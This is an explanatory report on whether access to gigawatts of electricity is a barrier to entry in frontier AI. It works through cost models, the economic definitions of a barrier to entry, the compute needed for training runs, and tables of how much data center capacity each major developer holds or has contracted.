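# Access to gigawatts of electricity as a barrier to entry in frontier AI

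## How can electricity be a barrier to entry in AI?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are organisations that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Training these models and running them for users takes hundreds of thousands of specialised chips in data centers. The biggest data centers now need as much electricity as a city. Companies therefore contract for very large blocks of electricity years ahead, and few organisations can get that much quickly.

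A barrier to entry is anything that keeps new firms out of a market that would otherwise attract them. Competition regulators have begun to apply the idea to electricity. The Autorité de la concurrence (2026), France's competition regulator, found that operators have difficulty getting access to the power grid and that this may affect competition in AI. The head of Mistral, a French AI developer, has told EU officials that enough electricity is "essential for effective competition", as Comte and Crofts reported for the news service MLex. Mistral would gain from any public help with power, so the remark is evidence of the company's interests as well as its lack of electricity.

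### Power, energy and the gigawatt

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over time. A 10-watt bulb that burns for an hour uses 10 watt-hours. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, or a thousand megawatts (MW). A site that draws 1 GW continuously for a year (8,760 hours) uses 8.76 terawatt-hours. Seattle uses about 9 terawatt-hours a year, which is why *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, equates 1 GW with the city's average demand. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and building permits, puts New York City's peak demand at 11 GW.

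A grid can have plenty of energy over the year and still be short of power on the hottest afternoon. According to Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, the US grid could recover 76 GW of spare capacity if data centers partly shut down at peak times, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent. He adds that this is technically hard, or operators would already be doing it. Operators compete mostly for the right to draw a given amount of power at any hour.

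Only part of that power reaches the computers. IT power is the capacity available to the computing hardware, while facility power also includes cooling and other overhead, which typically add 20 to 50 percent. According to Epoch AI, a typical site with 1 GW of facility power supplies about 710 MW to IT equipment, of which only about 410 MW goes to the AI chips. Epoch AI assumes by default that facility power is 1.2 times IT power at sites run by very large cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere. On those assumptions, a very large cloud company gets about 17 percent more computing from the same grid connection than other operators do.

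Operating capacity is the power a site can draw today, while contracted capacity is what somebody has promised, much of which may not exist yet. Builders open large sites in stages over months or years, and they change their plans. Crusoe, a data center developer, cut its planned Goodnight site in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four. Adding up contracted gigawatts can therefore overstate how much capacity a company has.

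### Who owns what

Several kinds of organization are involved in getting electricity to AI data centers. A utility delivers electricity to the customers in its area and usually owns the local wires. A grid operator balances supply and demand across a region and, in many places, helps decide when a large new customer may connect. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, own and run very large cloud data centers. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips or AI data centers. An energy-first developer secures land and power before it has an AI tenant. Sovereign funds, which invest a state's money, can finance any part of this.

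Several companies divide the work at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe develops the campus and its power supply, which starts with gas burned on site and draws more from the grid as the campus grows. Oracle holds the computing capacity inside the buildings. OpenAI rents that capacity and owns the models trained on it. At other sites, one company does nearly everything. Google, for instance, owns data centers, designs its own chips and trains its own models.

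A newcomer can therefore reach the frontier without owning a power connection, if a company that has one will rent to it. That company may have already promised the capacity to another customer, or may be a rival. Outsiders often cannot tell whether either is the case, because the terms for a given data center tend to be secret.

### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI's *Methodology* currently puts the capital cost of an AI data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Of that, $26 billion is for servers and networking, including the chips, and $12 billion is for buildings, land and utility works. The cost per gigawatt of facility power is lower, about $30 billion, because some of that power goes to cooling instead of servers.

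Power equipment is a small part of this cost. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that generators and turbines make up about 6 percent of a site's cost and transformers about 5 percent, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Together, they would cost a little over $4 billion on a $38 billion site. A company that builds its own full power plant pays more.

Electricity itself costs even less. In a cost model by Epoch AI, a site with 1 GW of IT power runs at 71 percent of capacity on average, overhead adds 14 percent to its electricity use, and power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The site therefore uses 7.1 terawatt-hours a year at a cost of $590 million, roughly 7 percent of its total yearly cost of $8.5 billion. Ostrovsky concludes that anyone prepared to pay for the chips can probably pay for the power.

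If electricity keeps newcomers out, a more likely reason is the wait for a connection, not the price. The same cost model spreads the price of servers over their working life by charging about 24 percent of it each year. On $26 billion of servers, that is about $520 million a month, whether or not they are switched on, compared with a monthly electricity bill of about $50 million. A company whose servers sit idle for lack of a connection therefore loses about ten times as much as it saves on electricity. It would pay far above the usual rate to be connected sooner, and so would every competitor in the same position.

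### Two definitions of a barrier

Economists disagree about what counts as a barrier to entry, and whether electricity counts depends on the definition. *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee, 2004) compares the two definitions that dominate competition law. For Joe Bain, a barrier is anything that lets established firms earn excess profit in the long run without attracting new competitors. The barrier's height depends on how far above the lowest achievable average cost those firms can keep their prices. George Stigler's narrower definition includes only costs that a newcomer must bear and established firms do not.

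They differ on whether size alone is a barrier. Schmalensee shows how with a small model in which customers buy a quantity Q = 1 − P at price P. Production costs nothing, but each entrant must first spend a sum F that it can't recover. Firms then compete by choosing how much to produce. With n firms in the market, each earns 1/(n+1)² before subtracting F. A monopolist earns 1/4. If one newcomer joins, each firm earns 1/9, so the newcomer stays out unless F is below 1/9. Two newcomers will enter only if F is below 1/16, and N newcomers only if F is below 1/(N+2)².

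If F is 0.12, nobody enters and the incumbent keeps its monopoly profit. Bain would call this a barrier to entry, but Stigler would not if the incumbent had also paid 0.12. Schmalensee prefers Bain's approach in competition cases because what the incumbent paid does not affect whether anyone enters.

Much depends on whether F is sunk, meaning that a firm cannot recover it on leaving the market. If a failed entrant could sell its site for what it cost, large scale alone would not protect incumbents. Spending on power sites is probably partly sunk. A site with a connection should find another buyer while connections are scarce, but AI chips lose value fast.

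The $38 billion price of a gigawatt site can be a barrier under Bain's definition, but not under Stigler's, because Amazon and Microsoft had to pay for their sites too. Stigler's definition does cover a deposit that a utility demands only from customers with weak credit, or the higher interest rate that a young company pays on its loans. A high electricity price that everybody pays meets neither definition.

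Delays don't fit either definition well, because Bain and Stigler wrote about the long run. Schmalensee suggests extending Bain's definition to anything that raises prices for a time by slowing entry, and notes that economists had produced very little theory and almost no systematic evidence about such delays. In a field as fast-moving as AI, a delay of a few years may matter more than a permanent difference in cost. For electricity, a workable definition of a barrier to entry is therefore a cost or delay that newcomers face and established firms do not, or no longer do. For example, a hyperscaler that connected its site when the queue was short no longer has to wait.

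### Raising rivals' costs

Barriers to entry can arise unintentionally, but firms can also create them on purpose. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, analysed how a dominant firm can profit by making its competitors' business more expensive. Predatory pricing, the better-known tactic, means selling at a loss from the first day until rivals give up. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, and it works even if no rival leaves the market, because rivals with higher costs produce less and the price rises.

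The strategy is profitable when it raises the dominant firm's price by more than it raises that firm's average cost. Suppose a product sells for $100, and the dominant firm buys up a scarce input, adding $2 to its own cost per unit and $10 to its rivals'. The rivals produce less, and the price rises to $106. The dominant firm now earns $4 more on each unit. If customers could easily switch to something else, the price would rise less and the strategy might lose money. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) later applied the model to "overbuying" of inputs and to mergers with suppliers.

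In a classic antitrust case, the aluminium maker Alcoa allegedly paid several utilities in 1914 to withhold power from rival producers, and bought no power from those utilities itself. Krattenmaker and Salop use the case in *Exclusion and Antitrust* to set out a two-step test. The first step is to ask whether the conduct materially raised rivals' costs. It did not if the other aluminium makers could have bought enough electricity elsewhere at no disadvantage. The second is to ask whether the firm thereby gained power over the price. It could not have done so if there was enough competition from imports or from steel.

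Few cases in AI will be as clear as Alcoa's, because hyperscalers use most of the power they buy. *Energy and Data Centers* (Binchet, Cousin and colleagues, 2026) summarises what the French regulator sees as risks to watch, including preferential supply deals for large digital companies and companies reserving more electricity or land than they need. Buying a supplier can have a similar effect, even without ill intent. The Milken Institute points out that when Google's parent Alphabet acquired the energy developer Intersect, a company that could have served many buyers became the private supplier of one. Under Krattenmaker and Salop's first step, however, the purchase harms a newcomer only if the newcomer cannot get comparable power on comparable terms from other developers.

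### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which produce an index of 2,600 (900 + 900 + 400 + 400). The index is 10,000 when one firm has the whole market and close to zero when the market is split among many tiny firms. US agencies generally regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated and one between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated.

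If a fifth firm entered that market and took 10 percent of it from the other four in proportion to their shares, the new shares would be 27, 27, 18, 18 and 10 percent. The index would fall to about 2,200, and the market would still be highly concentrated.

The result also depends on which stage of the supply chain one measures. If a single landlord controlled all the power and rented it equally to four frontier developers, the index would be 10,000 for power and 2,500 for models. Both numbers would be correct, but by choosing its tenants, the landlord would decide who could compete.

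### Four ways to be shut out

The most obvious barrier is the wait for a grid connection. In congested parts of France it can take five to seven years, Binchet and colleagues report, and in Britain and Ireland the queues stretch into the 2030s. Construction is quicker, since the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) took, or were due to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of building to reach 1 GW. Grid operators have traditionally served requests in order of arrival. The Belfer Center at Harvard reports that developers responded by filing several "phantom" requests for one project, which lengthens the wait for everyone behind them. Meanwhile, the computing capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that pace, it grows about elevenfold during a two-year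 wait.

Credit is another obstacle. A utility that builds a substation and power lines for one customer needs to know that the customer will still be paying in ten or fifteen years, and a bank that lends against a data center wants the same assurance about the tenant. Hyperscalers can point to large profits from older businesses, but a start-up may have to post collateral or find a stronger company to guarantee its payments. The guarantor will want something in return.

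The barrier also depends on the smallest site on which a newcomer could train a competitive model. At Epoch AI's rates, 100 MW of IT power costs roughly $4 billion, and a gigawatt costs roughly ten times as much. The cost of that smallest site is F in Schmalensee's model, and the market can hold fewer firms as F rises. The barrier therefore drops if developers learn to train good models with less computing, or to spread one training run over several smaller sites.

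Difficulty getting electrical equipment can also keep a newcomer out. A data center cannot open without transformers, and one that makes its own electricity needs turbines or other generators. A manufacturer with more orders than it can fill has good reason to favour a customer equipping ten sites over one equipping its first, and a company with cash can pay to reserve production before it has chosen a location. The equipment costs little compared with the chips, but a late transformer can leave billions of dollars' worth of servers idle.

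## How much power does it take to develop a frontier model?

Training one strong AI model takes tens of megawatts for a few months. A company needs a gigawatt or more to keep releasing such models and serve them to paying customers. A newcomer can therefore have enough power to train a good model but not enough to stay at the frontier.

### From operations to megawatts

Developers usually give the size of a training run in operations, which are individual additions or multiplications. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments a model is trained on. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. A model that uses 450 billion parameters at a time and is trained on 27 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. The figure 10²⁶ is a convenient round number for a large run, and some AI laws also use it as a threshold.

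Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 chips of this generation and a combined peak of 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second, which is also about 10¹⁵ per chip. Chips are idle much of the time until data arrives, so it is reasonable to assume that training achieves 40 percent of the peak, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip.

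A 90-day run lasts about 7.8 million seconds, and an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the server and network is included. The rest is arithmetic:

- One chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days.
- A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore needs 10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips.
- Those chips need 32,000 × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 45 megawatts of IT power.

Cooling and other overhead would bring this to 54–63 MW of facility power, around 6 percent of Seattle's average demand. The power per chip is fairly certain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1,453 watts per chip, which would raise the 45 MW to 47. Colossus needed about 300 MW, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

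The other assumptions matter more. At 30 percent of peak speed, the run would need 60 MW. Training for 180 days could halve the power needed but would delay the model by three months. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 performs twice as fast, would also halve the power but might reduce the model's quality.

Newer chips do more computation per watt. Nvidia's GB200 draws about 2.1 kilowatts and does the work of roughly two and a half H100s, according to Epoch AI. Amazon's Trainium2, which Anthropic uses heavily, is slower than an H100 but draws only about 870 watts. The table applies the same 90 days and 40 percent to all three chips.

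| Chip | Chips for 10²⁶ operations | IT power for 10²⁶ | IT power for 10²⁷ | Operations from 1 GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 32,000 | 45 MW | 450 MW | 2.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Trainium2 | 49,000 | 43 MW | 430 MW | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |
| GB200 | 13,000 | 27 MW | 270 MW | 3.7 × 10²⁷ |

A gigawatt of IT power with GB200 chips could train 37 models at once, each using 10²⁶ operations. A site with 1 GW of facility power could train about 26, because only some 710 MW reaches the IT equipment. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading AI supercomputers became 1.34 times as energy-efficient each year between 2019 and 2025. If that continues, the power needed for a training run of a given size will fall by about a quarter a year from better hardware alone.

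### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Frontier developers usually keep the size of their training runs secret, so outsiders have had to guess. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated the size of the company's training runs and that some models were well below 10²⁶ operations.

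The total includes post-training, the stage in which a model that has learned to predict text learns to solve problems and work as an assistant. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that McCandlish confirmed this on social media. Post-training has become a large part of the work, so a figure without it might have left out much of the power.

By the arithmetic above, Anthropic could have trained some of the leading models of 2026 with 45 MW or less. But the company has given no figures for individual models, and "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user who estimates the size of training runs, pointed out in reply to backslashN that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more without contradicting the statement. In one calculation, he assumes that training Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which would require about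 80 MW of GB200 chips for 90 days.

An estimate of 10²⁷ operations for a leading model would be ten times Anthropic's line of 10²⁶. Nesov expects runs of that size from the next generation. He guesses that a model whose main training Anthropic has postponed until January 2027 will take 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would require about 400 MW. His guesses have been too high before. He first estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took the computing power of about 50,000 H100s, then cut this to about 25,000 after the disclosure.

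A newcomer might also need more operations than Anthropic to reach the same quality. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. A company that needed three times as many operations would need 135 MW of H100s instead of 45 MW. Anthropic can also use a large model to help train a smaller one, and Nesov suspects it did so with one version of Opus. The smaller model's total might not include the operations spent on the large model, and a newcomer has no large model to use this way.

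### Where the rest of the power goes

OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI takes to be IT power. In a memo to investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. Epoch AI considers this estimate plausible given the known size of Anthropic's largest sites, though it comes from a rival and may be biased. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts these figures to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (each the computing capacity of one H100) for OpenAI and at least 1 million for Anthropic. A training run that needs 32,000 H100-equivalents would occupy about 3 percent of Anthropic's capacity.

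Spending shows roughly how companies divide the remainder, although a dollar buys more megawatts with some chips than with others. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on serving customers. Research took a larger share in the first half of 2026, when most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill went to research and development and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

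The evidence on OpenAI is older and secondhand. *Compute (AI Capabilities)*, a research wiki, cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1 billion on research and $1.8 billion on serving customers in 2024. By that estimate, about 69 percent of the total went to developing models, compared with 60 percent at Anthropic a year later.

Final training runs can account for only a small part of this spending. A 90-day run on 32,000 H100s uses 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, close to what Epoch AI thinks Anthropic paid in 2024, the run costs about $140 million. That is 1.6 percent of Anthropic's bill for the first half of 2026, so even ten such runs in six months would have left most of the research budget for other work.

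Developers test changes to a model's design and training data on small models before they commit to a large run. If a company runs 1,000 experiments, each using a hundredth as much computing as its final run, the experiments together use ten times as much as that run. For a final run of 10²⁶ operations, the experiments would take 10²⁷, which would require 450 MW of H100s for 90 days. Most ideas fail, and a company that can test more of them at once should find the good ones sooner.

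In reinforcement learning, a part of post-training, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts can take most of the computing. Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶ includes this work for the models it released, but presumably not for earlier trial runs and abandoned versions.

Models now write code, launch experiments and analyse the results inside the companies that built them. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they allocate their computing, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), AI-driven research accounted for about 12 percent of the computing that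 Anthropic used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, and safety work for about 6 percent.

Those percentages cover only the research budget, for a single week. If a company devoted a gigawatt to research, 12 percent would be 120 MW, enough for two training runs of 10²⁶ operations with some power to spare. This share could grow quickly. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs grow little. A company with more power could then run more AI researchers, and a newcomer could not make up the difference by hiring a few brilliant people.

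**Serving customers.** A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. With 450 billion parameters in use, Nesov's guess for the Opus 4 models, each token takes 9 × 10¹¹ operations. Serving about 110 trillion tokens therefore takes as many operations as a 10²⁶-operation training run. Ten million people who each used 100,000 tokens a day, which is easy with a coding agent, would use that many tokens in under four months. Serving also tends to use chips less efficiently than training, so it needs more power for the same number of operations.

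Some capacity is idle at any given moment. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies regularly publish a breakdown of their computing, with a category for idle chips, such as spares, machines under repair and new racks not yet in use. Nobody yet publishes one for a whole company. It would show how much of the frontier developers' power goes to research that a newcomer would have to match, and how much goes to serving customers that a newcomer does not yet have.

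### A low barrier to one model, a high barrier to the next

Building 45 MW of capacity costs about $1.7 billion at Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt. Renting it for 90 days costs $140 million in 2024 prices. Epoch AI reports that the price of a chip-hour rose by about 30 percent in 2026, which would bring the rental cost to around $180 million. Electricity accounts for only about $8 million of that. Many well-funded start-ups and a medium-sized government could afford such a run, if the chips were available to rent.

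A smaller minimum site also allows more firms to compete. If the market in Schmalensee's model can support four firms when each must build a gigawatt site, it can support 22 when each needs only a 45 MW site that costs about one twenty-second as much. The model assumes that firms pay the cost of entry once and then sell identical products indefinitely. An AI developer, however, has to pay for a new AI model every few months, because customers can switch to a better one, and for the research behind each model.

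Research on that scale requires either a lot of revenue or very patient investors. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That was more than five times what it spent on computing to serve customers, and much of the difference paid for research. A newcomer with 45 MW could train a model but would have little capacity left to run it for customers, so it would earn little to fund the next one.

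A newcomer could enter the market without a large site of its own by letting a cloud company serve its model in exchange for a share of the income, as Anthropic does for part of its business. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic reportedly gives up about half of its gross margin on such sales, and that OpenAI used to get only 20 percent of the revenue when Microsoft served its models. The newcomer would therefore have less money for research than an established developer would make from the same customers.

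The amount needed to keep up is also rising fast. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has tripled each year. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that computing took 58 percent of Anthropic's revenue in that quarter, so even a company with very fast-growing sales is spending more than half its revenue to keep up.

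Newcomers can get by with less power by copying published methods, or by specialising in one kind of task and skipping most of the experiments. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have stayed fairly close to the leaders in quality. Such a company can be useful and even profitable on tens of megawatts. But to overtake the leaders, it would have to find better methods than theirs with a small fraction of their capacity for testing ideas.

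## Who holds the gigawatts, and how concentrated are they?

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 3.3 GW of operating capacity at the end of 2025. By November 2026 they had signed contracts for at least 25 GW, most of it unbuilt. Google has more AI computing than either company, but splits it among cloud customers, recommendation systems and its AI lab, Google DeepMind.

### Capacity by company

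The table gives all capacity in gigawatts. Operating figures are for the end of the year unless they name a month.

| Company | Operating | Contracted or under construction | Only announced or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.2 (2023), 0.6 (2024), 1.9 (2025) | 10 at a campus in Ohio; 1.75 at Stargate New Mexico; 0.46 from TensorWave | 3.2 at Project Camellia; 5–6 operating in total by the end of 2026; at least 10 in 2027 |
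| Anthropic | 0.25–0.4 (2024), 1.4 (2025) | About 15, of which 5.9–9.6 at specific sites | 5 operating in total in 2026, 9.5 in 2027, over 15 in 2028 |
| Google | About 4.8 (2025), of which DeepMind uses a little under half | Under 1.53 at its largest tracked site | – |
| Meta | Up to 2.6 (2025), of which its AI lab uses about half | 1.63 at Hyperion | – |
| SpaceX/xAI | 0.15 (2024), 0.7 (2025), 0.95 at Colossus 2 alone (November 2026) | 1.53 at Colossus 2 | – |
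| Microsoft | Under 0.82 at its largest tracked site (November 2026) | 2.26 at Fairwater Wisconsin | – |
| Amazon | 1.04 at New Carlisle (November 2026) | 1.93 at New Carlisle | – |

OpenAI's figures for itself are firmer than its estimate of 1.4 GW for Anthropic. The table gives Anthropic a range of roughly 0.25 to 0.4 GW for 2024, calculated by applying two percentages to OpenAI's 0.6 GW. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic's cloud bill that year was just over 40 percent of OpenAI's, and a year later its power capacity was about 70 percent of OpenAI's.

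The totals for Google, Meta and SpaceX are rough conversions from computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, and that Meta owned 2.3 million, some of them not yet installed. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts one Google site at 237 MW of IT power for 199,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.2 kilowatts each. OpenAI's chips average about 1.1 kilowatts each. The table uses the higher rate for Google and the lower one for Meta and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI.

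The rows overlap, so they do not add up to a total. For example, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana counts toward both Amazon and Anthropic, which uses it. Planned capacity at a site also includes the capacity already running there. The last column is empty for five companies because their planned sites come from Epoch AI, which lists a site only once construction has started.

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter that draws on reporting by The Information, Anthropic is heading for 5 GW by the end of 2026. To get there, it would have to add 3.6 GW in one year, about two and a half times the capacity it had at the start of the year.

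### OpenAI's lease in Ohio

In August 2026, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a 10 GW campus at a former uranium processing plant in Ohio. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will own and operate it. The first 800 MW of computing capacity should open in 2028, and construction will run through 2032 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). More than 90 percent of the campus will therefore be unfinished when OpenAI moves in.

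The 10 GW figure is for the new energy infrastructure that will support the site. If cooling and other overhead add 20 to 40 percent to IT power, the computers will get 7.1 to 8.3 GW. That is still about four times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. SB Energy plans to spend $33 billion on a power plant and $4.2 billion on transmission lines.

OpenAI relied on a credit backstop from Nvidia to get the lease. Nvidia promised to cover payments for the first 4.25 GW if OpenAI can't. Deutscher cites a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia would also pay up to $105 billion if OpenAI abandoned the lease and SB Energy had to sell the site at a loss. Nvidia has a strong motive to help because the campus is due to hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of its chips. A newcomer that wanted a similar lease would have to persuade Nvidia, or an equally rich backer, that it would be as good a customer.

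OpenAI's other deals vary a lot in how firm they are. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reported that TensorWave, a neocloud, has agreed to supply 457 MW of capacity over six years, using chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD. Project Camellia is less certain. *Новый масштаб гонки за мощностями* (Darth Sahara, 2026) gives its size as 3.2 GW and its cost as $20 billion. At Epoch AI's rate of $12 billion per gigawatt for buildings, land and utility works, 3.2 GW would cost about $38 billion before any chips, so either the budget covers only part of the project or the project will be smaller at first.

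OpenAI's overall plans also change quickly. In February 2026 it told investors it was targeting about $600 billion in computing spending, and a July presentation raised the target to $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

### Anthropic's contracts and warnings

Anthropic has revealed more about its contracts because it had to describe them to prospective shareholders. It published a registration statement (Form S-1) for its share offering on October 26, 2026, and had published *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) by November 17.

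Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments differ widely. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) estimates $542 to $567 billion from the first version of the company's IPO filing. The amendments of November 2 and November 10 gave totals of $895.4 billion and $900.9 billion, respectively. At least part of the increase comes from what each total includes. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that the first version left the overall figure blank and listed overlapping categories.

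According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion of the commitments falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and about half of the total falls due after 2030. Some agreements require payment even if Anthropic does not use the capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a company that orders too little capacity loses customers to competitors, while one that orders too much may be unable to pay.

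The commitments total about 15 GW. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) matched between 5.9 and 9.6 GW to specific sites, including about 2.5 GW from on-site gas plants. Between 36 and 61 percent of the contracted capacity therefore has no known location. Large supply deals may explain some of the gap, because a cloud company can fulfil them from many sites. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* lists up to 5 GW from Amazon and about 3.5 GW of Google's chips, which the chip designer Broadcom will supply between 2027 and 2031.

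Some of the contracts are also conditional. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that $213.8 billion of commitments depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or carry rights to terminate. Only $4.3 billion of that falls due by September 30, 2027, so the uncertainty is mostly about later capacity. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller developer because it buys from many suppliers.

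In the November 2 amendment, Anthropic also warned investors that access to power limits data center expansion in several markets, including the United States, and that power plants, transmission lines and grid connections can take years, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s SEC Filing Cites Power Limits as FT Reports $3.4 Billion Deal* (2026). *Anthropic says it will be burning lots of natural gas* (Collins, 2026) reported that the first version had already warned about the cost of natural gas. Companies list many risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning alone is weak evidence of a shortage.

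The contract terms are better evidence. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's power and data center agreements run for 20 years, while its equipment leases from Broadcom run for five. Anthropic must also pay uncapped fuel costs, and it has guaranteed up to $500 million of a data center provider's power purchases. A company that could easily buy electricity as needed would have little reason to accept such terms, although a new power plant's lenders might have insisted on them anyway.

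The filing describes a strategy of securing buildings early and buying chips later. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by June 30 it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Its landlords can borrow from banks against those leases.

### The largest sites

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks individual sites by IT power. The table combines the ranking's November 2026 figures, in megawatts, with a list of owners and users that Epoch AI published in June.

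| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | Operating | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 1,925 (2028) |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | SpaceX, Cursor, Anthropic | 946 | 1,531 (2027) |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | Under 1,531 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | Under 824 | 2,263 (2028) |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | OpenAI | Under 824 | 1,750 (2028) |
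| Hyperion | Meta | Meta | Under 824 | 1,632 (2028) |

Only one site had passed a gigawatt of IT power by November 2026. Companies with several gigawatts spread them over many places. Even a single site is often a group of buildings, because Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data center if they share a chip owner or operator.

Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements and permits, then studies satellite images. Chips produce a lot of heat, and most modern AI data centers have cooling equipment outside the building or on the roof. Analysts count the units, measure the fans and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, using a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Power supplies and lights also give off heat, so the analysts divide the result by an allowance for these to get IT power.

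The number and size of a building's cooling fans can give a close estimate of its cooling capacity. For one Google building in Omaha, which has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, Epoch AI calculated 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 MW by the industry's usual conversion.

If Epoch AI knows how many chips a site holds, it multiplies that number by the server power per chip and adds 14 percent for other IT equipment. This method is more reliable, but companies rarely disclose chip counts. Permits for backup generators provide another check. For Stargate Abilene, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

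Because analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, Epoch AI's cooling model initially gave 1.5 GW for the Fairwater site in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. The model does not work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside, so Epoch AI needs other evidence for them.

Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. New Carlisle could therefore plausibly have from 740 to 1,450 MW, and Colossus 2 from 680 to 1,320 MW. The order of the top three could easily be wrong.

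Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. In mid-November the database held 96 sites, 76 of them operating, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026). A year earlier, it had covered 13 sites and about 15 percent of the world's AI computing. The list therefore grew partly because of better searching, and comparing its totals at two dates would exaggerate how fast the industry is building. Sites under 100 MW are harder to find, and a newcomer's first site would probably be that small.

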